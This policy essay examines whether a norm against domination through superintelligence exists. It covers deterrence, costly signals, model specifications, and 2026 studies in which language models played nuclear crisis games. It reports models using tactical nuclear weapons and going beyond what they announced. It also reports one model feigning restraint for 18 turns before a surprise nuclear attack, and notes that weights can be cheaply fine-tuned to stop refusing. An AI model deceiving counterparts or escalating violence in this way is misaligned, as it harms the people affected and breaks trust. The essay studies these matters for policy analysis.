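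Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in 2024 that a lead in superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. His *Situational Awareness* was read well outside the field, including by Ivanka Trump, who recommended it publicly. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws on the Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improved themselves very quickly.

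The Gulf War shows that a technological lead can help defeat an army in the desert. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even so, Iraq did not give in to threats from the superior coalition.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his claims about nuclear forces. Pimpale identifies three conditions for nuclear retaliation. To prevent it, an attacker would have to keep at least one of them from being met.

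- Leaders must be able and willing to order the reply. An attacker might kill them first or, as Aschenbrenner suggests, use drones to threaten every opposing leader with instant death.
- Enough weapons must survive the attack. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and that millions of mouse-sized drones could locate and sabotage missiles on land.
- The reply must do damage that the attacker cares about. Shelters or missile defences might prevent this, and Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

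An attacker would need to defeat only one condition, but would have to defeat it almost completely. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% for each submarine, it is still about 90%, and a one-in-ten risk of losing several cities would deter most governments. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the others. But the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to rely on an estimate of its chances.

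Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence might give one country a monopoly on power. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.) A companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, concedes that this would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction, which it calls "a high bar". It then describes several weapons that might make this possible.

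They argue mainly that rivals would act before the outcome was clear. A country that feared another's lead could sabotage that country's AI projects, starting with covert operations to spoil the training of new systems and escalating, if necessary, to attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. If it worked, fear alone would prevent domination, and nobody would need a norm.

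*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this kind of deterrence promising but predicts that it will slow AI development rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### Doubts about the lead

An advantage also has to last long enough to use. Bostrom compared when the United States and the Soviet Union mastered six strategic technologies, and found gaps of about one month, for putting a person in space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He argued that even a short lead might be enough if progress accelerated. If two projects each need nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and another three to reach strong superintelligence, then a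 project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system was doing most of the work of improving itself.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar argument about the United States and China. A small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did the research, and the leader could use it to interfere with its rival's projects and build an economic and then a military advantage. Pimpale is less sure, because AI built by current methods would need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, and several projects might advance at the same time. Secrets also leak, new weapons need physical tests, and armies take time to learn to use them. Anthropic put the American lead over China in May 2026 at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

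In a dissenting note for Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to overpower everyone else. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with plundering everyone else.

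AI budgets have grown greatly since 2014. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from a Washington research institute, says that Amazon invested $100 billion in 2025. On Christiano's reasoning, a firm of that size would need only about a hundredfold gain. That gain is still enormous, but discussing companies and states together is no longer absurd. His point about confiscation is no weaker, because data centres are large, fixed and within reach of the police.

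*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, another Washington institute, is a more cautious analysis. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, is imminent or already exists, but concludes that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The leading country would have to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives and turn the results into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

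CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. It could increase economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, provide new military capabilities, escape its makers' control, or disrupt domestic politics. The last two could leave the leading country weaker than before, so the country with the best AI would not necessarily win. But AGI here means human-level AI, a lower standard than Aschenbrenner's superintelligence, so he could accept most of this analysis and reply that the decisive advantage comes later.

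*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a different objection, that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own. A country that used them to gain a decisive advantage might lose that advantage to the systems themselves. The paper also lists open questions about the strategy, including what the advantage would look like, how intelligent the systems would have to be, and whether persuasion could achieve it without violence. Specialists also disagree about whether AGI would make it easier or harder for one country to dominate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors. The second outcome would be dangerous, but it would make domination by one country harder.

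Aschenbrenner has described a technology that would defeat nuclear retaliation if it worked as he imagines, but he has not shown that anyone could build it or be confident enough to rely on it. The doubters have shown that the obstacles are large, but not that they are permanent. Governments' beliefs about the technology may matter as much politically as who is right.

### What governments have said

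President Trump's government has said that it wants to dominate AI. Its AI Action Plan, quoted by Pimpale, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The National Security Strategy of Trump's second term, quoted by CSIS, says that AI "will decide the future of military power". According to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026), Trump told reporters in July that America's goal "must be to dominate the future", and that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period".

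None of this is a threat to end other countries' independence. A government can want to dominate AI the way a company dominates a market, and much of American policy concerns chips, data centres and exports. But in his remark Trump connected leadership in AI with winning in general, and he did not say what the winner should refrain from doing. Vladimir Putin was blunter in 2017, saying that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world.

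China's official language has been closer to a prohibition. Its 2021 position paper on military AI reportedly asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage. If so, it goes further than any of the American statements, although it would also suit a country that was behind, as a nuclear ban would have suited the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere renunciation of advantage. (Anthropic is an American competitor of Chinese AI companies and has an interest in the policies it recommends.)

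Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune (2026) reported China's view under the headline *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*.

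The name suggests more than the agenda contains, because Trump's officials now use "superintelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the November talks in Shenzhen, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said neither country should have illusions about their differences over the technology. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him on the aims, which are to prevent misunderstandings, warn each other of serious incidents, compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

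After the talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, so Bessent is the only source for it.

A rule of this kind addresses the risk that machines start or escalate a war by mistake. It would not stop a president or a party leader from deciding, with full human judgment, to dominate other countries. It might help indirectly, because the fear among conspirators that Bostrom describes depends on their needing other people to cooperate. Officers who must take part in a decision can object to it or refuse. But a rule that required one human to approve each decision would leave very few people who could refuse.

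Trump made clear in Shenzhen that he did not want the talks to produce outside control. VOA reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it", by which he seems to have meant that Americans should monitor it.

### What firms have said

Anthropic's *2028* gives the clearest account by an AI company of the lead it wants and why. The company wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. It recommends tighter controls on chip exports and measures to stop Chinese firms from copying American models by collecting their answers. It argues that a Chinese lead would help the Communist Party repress its own people and would shift the military balance. It also expects a close race to make companies and governments careless about safety.

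Aschenbrenner estimates that a lead of that length could be decisive. Anthropic does not claim this, and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. But it expects the lead to give the United States power over China. In its favourable scenario, "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression, and the United States gains leverage to secure Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Using leverage can mean anything from making an attractive offer to coercion, and the paper does not specify how far the United States should go.

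*2028* says that Anthropic hopes for peaceful relations and does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and that elected governments should be responsible for shaping the rules for AI. These statements express good will but do not limit what elected governments may do with their lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*).

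Two other company documents are said to come closer to setting a limit. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) reportedly calls for an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, with totalitarian rule as the main concern. OpenAI's charter reportedly commits the company to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. If so, the essay would chiefly protect people from their own governments, and the charter would let OpenAI judge how much concentration is undue. Neither would clearly forbid a democracy from dominating a foreign rival.

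Aschenbrenner, who no longer speaks for a company, offers the most definite promise of restraint. He proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on who could have the technology. He prefers to wait until then because he expects that rivals who know they cannot win will have to negotiate.

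The deal combines coercion with restraint. The United States would use its superiority to make other countries give up a technology, and then promise not to use the same superiority for anything worse. Like the Baruch plan, it asks the weaker side to trust the stronger one after giving up the means to resist. Aschenbrenner himself writes that it would be difficult for anyone "to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". He puts his hope in the wisdom of the American founders, which is not much of a guarantee for people in Beijing. (Patell and Guest have studied how a country could make such a promise believable.)

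### Restraint as a grand strategy

"Restraint" has a different meaning in American foreign policy. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the CSIS paper, use it for a grand strategy of fewer military commitments, looser alliances and more investment at home. They argue that nuclear deterrence and Russia's relative decline already make the United States secure, and that a Chinese lead in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten the American homeland. They conclude that Washington should spend on data, computing power, energy and supply chains, and cut back its military commitments abroad.

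A country that followed this advice would have less reason to dominate anyone, and it might frighten its rivals less because it would keep fewer forces near them. But Lonergan and Jensen defend restraint because they think it benefits the United States, and they still want the country to try to lead the world in AI. If domination became easy and safe, a president who accepted their argument would have little reason not to pursue it. They also assume that nuclear deterrence will keep working, but decisive AI superiority would end it.

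### Campaigns about other dangers

Most campaigners have focused on accidents, misuse and the loss of human control. In July 2026 Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican issued a declaration on "disarming AI". Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which governments would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. He thinks this is possible because no responsible country wants a catastrophe. That is a good reason for rivals to cooperate against a shared danger, but it doesn't extend to domination, which a country that expects to become dominant has no reason to fear.

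Others would prohibit the technology itself. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Wang, who doubted that humanity could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent anyone from using superintelligence to dominate others. But it would be a norm against acquiring the technology, and would not restrict how a country used it after acquiring it anyway.

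### Whether a norm exists

The statements sort roughly as follows.

| Position | Who comes closest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may seek or use decisive superiority | China's 2021 paper, reportedly | Evidence that China would hold back if it were ahead |
| A rival may not have it | Anthropic, Aschenbrenner | A limit on one's own side, apart from Aschenbrenner's promise after victory |
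| Our side should have it | Trump, the AI Action Plan | Any account of what "dominance" permits |

On this evidence, no norm against domination through AI exists yet. American officials can say publicly that they want to dominate AI and lose little by it, so they have no reason to complain about such a norm, as Dulles did about the nuclear "tabu". Critics such as Greminger find the language worrying, but neither voters nor allies have made Trump withdraw it.

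Traces of a wider norm against domination exist. The UN Charter forbids conquest whatever technology is used, and people who want AI superiority usually defend it as protection against someone else's tyranny. They seem to expect their audience to object to domination pursued for its own sake. Still, a government can sincerely believe it is preventing tyranny while ending another country's independence.

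The US government and American companies agree that a rival with decisive superiority would be intolerable. If China thinks the same about the United States, each country already accepts half of a norm against domination: that the other should not dominate. For now, that belief mainly gives both countries a reason to achieve decisive superiority first.

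## Whether a promise not to dominate could be believed

Aschenbrenner's deal rests on a promise that the United States would leave its rivals alone after winning the race to superintelligence. China would have to decide whether to believe this while it could still act. If it did not believe the promise, it might attack first. Patell and Guest therefore present American restraint as a way for the United States to protect itself, rather than as a favour to its rivals. They ask what an American government could do to make the promise credible before it had decisive superiority.

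### When a rival would attack first

A simple calculation shows how much the promise has to achieve. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units of value if another state dominated it, and that a war to stop this now would cost it 20. It attacks first if

chance of superiority × chance the leader uses it to dominate × 100 > 20

These numbers are illustrative. If the rival is certain that the leader will gain superiority and sees a 0.5 chance that the leader would then dominate it, its expected loss is 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50, and it attacks. If it puts the chance of superiority at 0.3 instead, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, and it waits.

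Patell and Guest's formal model covers the case where superiority is certain. The leader must then persuade its rival that the chance of domination is no higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination, which is 20% here. If the leader had only a 30% chance of gaining superiority, the rival could accept up to about a 67% chance that the leader would use it to dominate. This is why they think restraint could work in realistic conditions, where nobody knows whether decisive superiority is possible, but would be very hard to make credible if everybody knew that superiority was coming. A rival that expected to catch up would need reassurance for only a few years.

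The calculation assumes that an attack would succeed. If it had only an even chance of stopping the leader, the rival would not attack unless its expected loss exceeded 40. Reassurance can also backfire, because a government that makes elaborate promises about a weapon suggests that it expects to have one. Suppose American pledges cut the perceived chance that superiority would lead to domination from 0.5 to 0.4, but raised the perceived chance of superiority from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected loss would rise from 15 to 24, and the rival would attack. Patell and Guest see this danger in new rules for secret weapons programmes, though they expect the reassurance to outweigh it.

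### Old penalties and new intentions

Governments normally make promises believable by accepting a penalty for breaking them. But a penalty that would hurt a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine of $100 billion would matter little to a state whose economy had grown many times over. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing later trade or cooperation, but a dominant state might not need either.

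The type shift problem is that intentions can change. A rival may believe that the current president doesn't want to dominate anyone and still worry about the next one, or about what the current one will want once domination is easy. No official has ever held that much power, so rivals have no record to judge by. In the nuclear case, Truman refused to hand the bomb to the armed forces, and less than five years later Eisenhower wanted to destroy the "tabu" on using it.

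### Four kinds of costly signal

Patell and Guest adapt a model by the political scientist James Fearon. One state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the state gains superiority and chooses whether to dominate. A restrained state gains nothing from domination, while an aggressive one gains a great deal. The signals differ in when they burden the state and whether its later behaviour affects that burden.

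| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

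Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive state has more reason to pay them than a restrained one. Suppose, again for illustration, that domination is worth 100 to the aggressive state and that either type would lose 20 in a war. If the signal costs 10, both will pay it to avoid the war, so the rival learns nothing. If it costs 30, the restrained state would rather fight, while the aggressive state would still pay because it expects to end up with 70. The aggressive state would refuse only if the signal cost more than 120, but the restrained state would refuse at anything above 20.

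The payment doesn't change later behaviour either. Once the state has spent 30, it can dominate and finish with 70 or hold back and finish with −30. Dominating still leaves it 100 better off than holding back, as it did before the payment. Instalment costs have the same defect, since the later payments fall due whether or not the state dominates anyone.

A state can make its promise believable by tying its hands, so that it suffers a penalty if it breaks the promise, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize. If the prize is worth 100 and the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive state has nothing to gain by breaking the promise. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell whether the state is aggressive. With a smaller penalty, an aggressive state makes the promise, waits until it has superiority and breaks it.

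It is hard to see who would impose such a large penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments would have lost most of their leverage. Patell and Guest think a country would still lose something by breaking its promise, because it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to deter it.

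The paper's appendix gives one case in which a penalty for breaking the promise would reveal a state's intentions. An aggressive state might be so afraid of losing an unused lead that it would rather fight now than promise restraint and keep the promise. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 120 and the fear at least as bad as the war. The state would then reveal its intentions by refusing to make the promise, though a rival could hardly count on it to refuse.

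Reducible costs need to be just as large, but they don't depend on anyone's indignation. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would serve as a deposit without a fixed return date, so the United States couldn't simply wait to get them back before attacking. But a deposit would have to stay valuable in a much richer world (Patell and Guest suggest, very tentatively, historical artefacts), and a dominant state might take it back by force. Attacking the host and the rival at the same time would be harder, though, than attacking the rival alone.

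A more drastic version would cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar penalty. United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an enemy that could fake evidence of an American first strike could disable American forces, and few governments would accept that risk.

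### Laws that would slow a president down

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-designed weapons, and require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, nuclear or not.

The effect of such laws would depend heavily on their wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Much of such an attack might also count as covert action. In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets a president inform only eight senior members of Congress about covert action, and sometimes delay informing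 them.

A determined president could break these laws, but they would still have some value because they would give more people the right to learn of a plan and object to it. Bostrom's argument about conspirators suggests that this would make a plan harder to carry out. But a Chinese official would know that presidents have stretched the existing rules. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits undeclared wars.

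### Taking the option away

If a state could not dominate others, they would not need to trust its promise not to. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that removes the option in advance. A developer might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or systems that have them but refuse to use them for domination, whoever asks. Engineers might also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. It would be simpler to build missiles that do not work inside a particular country's airspace, since detecting a missile's location is easier than determining who started a war.

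Rivals would have to be able to check both that the systems they had been shown were safe and that there were no others. Inspectors are still developing methods for checking that a system is safe, and developers who want to protect their secrets would limit what inspectors could see. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking most of the large computing facilities in the United States.

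Even a perfectly obedient model could produce inventions that its owners later misused. An AI system that improves sensors for earthquake research might also make submarines easier to find. Once engineers had the design, they would no longer need the model. A ban broad enough to prevent this would rule out much useful science, which few governments would give up to reassure a rival.

Successor systems are a further obstacle, because AI already helps to build new AI, and a model that refuses to help with domination might help to build one that would. Each generation would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make this reliable. If it were reliable, people might be unable to correct a model whose principles turned out to be wrong, and whoever controlled the method could use it to make bad principles permanent.

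### What a published specification says

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents developers publish on how their AI systems should behave, including what to refuse. The United States has already endorsed the principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Even if operators could get around the rule, it would still be a signal, and the government could strengthen it by auditing any removal of the rule and limiting who could use models without it.

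Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the specification for the company's Claude models, already tells Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. It also treats a takeover by any group of people using AI, including Anthropic's own staff, as one of the worst outcomes. It sets a few absolute limits but mostly explains its reasons, because the company wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with them.

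The word "illegitimate" leaves unclear the case that matters most for this subject. Suppose an elected president, with the approval of Congress, asked for help designing weapons to disarm China. The decision would be lawful at home, but the people losing their independence would be abroad. A rule about sovereignty would cover this case more clearly. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the constitution's transparency but notes that many parts give broad principles without clear-cut rules. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* finds it extremely unclear what Claude should do when the people controlling it are illegitimate, for instance because they stole it.

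The specification also does not cover every Claude model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that Anthropic wrote it for general-access models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. A rival government would worry most about models for the American military, and Anthropic told TIME that these "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

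Anthropic can also change Claude's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and Anthropic will find mistakes in it. That is sensible for a company learning how to train its models, but a promise to a rival has to hold even when the promiser wants to change it. An essay in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds, configures and sells the model. If so, China would be relying on Anthropic, and on how the American government used whatever power it had over Anthropic.

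### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might have absorbed the nuclear taboo without anyone putting it in a specification. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether they have.

For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

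At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated drastic choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

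The games also illustrate why past behaviour is a poor guarantee. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of violence, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time at the middle levels, where nuclear use began. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. In one of those games it spent 18 turns building a reputation for backing away from its threats, then launched a large nuclear attack on the next turn. Gemini had just cited this reputation as a reason to expect a conventional move. A type shift in a real government might look much the same, but would be harder to study.

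Payne offers two explanations for the weakness of the taboo in his games. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because no crisis has tested it hard enough. The design of the games probably also contributed. In some scenarios, the player read that its opportunity might not come again. Deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. No people played the same games for comparison, though officials in Cold War games were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

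*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the second study, had very different results. It tested eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios. Half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, added sentences about threats to that country's survival, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

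In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. But nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted whole games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of such games would include it. The remaining difference probably arises because Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, while the benchmark's models answered a single question.

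Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, and the study had no group of human experts to compare with the models. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, so a government's published promise can at least appear in a model's reasoning.

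The benchmark results are consistent with the idea that models have learned the nuclear taboo as people hold it, with strong reluctance to use the weapons and much less reluctance to threaten to use them. That would be a poor start for a norm against domination, which would have to cover threats. Companies have released newer models since both studies, and the figures may not hold for them.

### RAND's alternatives

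Two proposals from RAND depend less on the good intentions of the stronger state. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would add public assurances, better intelligence about the other side's progress, and continued investment so that neither falls far behind. He puts most weight on resilience, by which he means dispersing and protecting AI facilities, improving cybersecurity and preparing society to keep working through disruption.

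Mazarr offers this as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's projects. He thinks that threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to attack. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single point at which one country could impose its will. If he is right, decisive superiority is unlikely, and modest assurances might be enough.

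He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His central pledge also has a commitment problem, because it binds the side that is falling behind, which has the most reason to attack. If that government came to face an expected loss of 50, it would have the same reason to break the pledge that it would have for attacking if there were no pledge.

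Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put even less weight on promises. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-based weapons, so that the country could ride out the transition to AGI whoever reached it first. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. Like Mazarr, they take as a model the Cold War, when each superpower was safer because the other could not disarm it.

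Patell and Guest mainly try to reduce one term in the illustrative calculation, the chance that the leader would use its superiority. Resilience reduces the chance that the leader gains superiority, or the rival's loss if it is dominated. If superiority were certain and domination as likely as not, a rival that could cut its loss from 100 to 30 would expect to lose 15 and would not attack. Where resilience is possible, it seems more dependable than trust. But if it works well enough, nobody has decisive superiority, so we still don't know whether a leader that had it would hold back.

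The approaches can also conflict. Mazarr proposes hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from attack, but to guarantee that it had no secret AI systems, the United States would have to reveal where all its facilities were. The RAND proposals were written for Washington, and they would reassure Beijing only if China became resilient too. The United States would have to tolerate that, even though it would make China harder to coerce.

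### What an internalised norm could add

In Patell and Guest's model, the restrained state needs no penalty to hold it back because it places no value on domination. An internalised norm would work similarly, by making leaders want domination less. This matters for the power shift problem because a penalty has to grow as domination becomes more valuable, while a principled refusal does not. Rusk, for example, objected to killing civilians in Vietnam on principle, not because he had calculated the consequences.

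A norm might also help with the type shift problem if enough people held it. A new president may not share his predecessor's convictions, but he has to work with mostly the same officers, officials, engineers and voters, who can refuse orders, resign, leak plans or vote against him. The nuclear record suggests that such people restrain a leader more than his own conscience does, because Eisenhower and Nixon did not share the taboo and still had to reckon with people who did. A state with decisive superiority could ignore foreign critics, so only people at home could restrain its leader, and only while he needed their help.

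AI systems that did the work of those officers and engineers might uphold the norm in their place. Anthropic is attempting something like this when it tries to get Claude to agree with its reasons, as it hopes Claude will. But a developer can change every copy of a model by retraining it once, while a general who wants a different answer from ten thousand officers has to persuade or replace them one at a time.

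A norm restrains the people who hold it more reliably than it reassures others, because rivals cannot see whether a government holds it. President Bush decided in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons against Iraq, but the Iraqis had no way of knowing that. A government might sincerely have no wish to dominate anyone and still provoke an attack from a rival that did not believe it.

A state's conduct over many years would be the best evidence that it meant its promise. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in using each new AI capability, so that others do not conclude it means to subjugate them. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, though, an aggressive state could give up the smaller gains from using each capability too, in pursuit of a larger one. Other products of a norm, such as officials who object in public and laws that survive a change of government, would be harder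 to fake, because thousands of people would have to keep up the pretence.

The more likely the rival thinks the leader is to gain superiority, the more convincing this evidence would have to be. In the first example, a rival that saw a 0.3 chance of superiority would wait even if it thought the leader was as likely as not to use it to dominate, so a fairly weak norm might be enough. If the rival were certain that superiority was coming, the norm would have to be strong enough to bring its estimate of the chance of domination below one in five, before the leader had ever faced the temptation to dominate.

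## Which causes of the nuclear taboo are present for AI

Historians can identify several causes of the nuclear taboo, but not all of them are present for AI. The table compares the two cases as of late 2026.

| Cause | Nuclear weapons | Domination through AI |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that horrified people | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the fallout from Bravo | None so far |
| An act everyone can recognise | A nuclear explosion | No single act |
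| Visible harm to civilians | Burns, radiation sickness, contaminated milk | Possibly little, or slow and hard to trace |
| Fear that others would later do the same | Strong once the Soviets had the bomb | Present while leads are short, absent if one becomes permanent |
| Workable alternatives to use | Conventional forces | Economic growth, trade and better defences |
| Repeated occasions for restraint | Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Vietnam, the Gulf | None with decisive superiority, some with smaller leads |
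| Outsiders able to press the holders | Allies, neutral governments, protesters | Present now, but superiority could end their leverage |

### Horror and visible harm

Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that governments made the nuclear rules in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not yet caused mass deaths. But the bombings did not horrify most Americans at first, and Tannenwald finds that most American leaders saw them as a continuation of the air war against Japan. The fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately. Revulsion spread in the 1950s, when people learned about fallout.

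In 1945 people could class the atomic bomb with incendiaries, or with poison gas, which armies had mostly stopped using. The Franck report, which some of the bomb's scientists wrote that June, suggested that armies might avoid using the bomb too, because the public would disapprove of it. People can likewise class domination through AI with conquest, which nearly every government now condemns, or with ordinary technological superiority, which governments pursue openly and boast about.

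The comparison people choose would probably depend on how much suffering they could see. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) classes AGI with information technologies such as computer networks and radio, and thinks leaders are less inclined to control these because their harms are mostly intangible. States have signed binding treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, but have only informal arrangements on cyberattacks and no agreement restricting automation. Visibility may not be the only reason, since networks and automation are also far more useful than nerve gas, and governments seldom ban what their economies depend on. Like networks and automation, AI is economically useful and its harms are mostly intangible.

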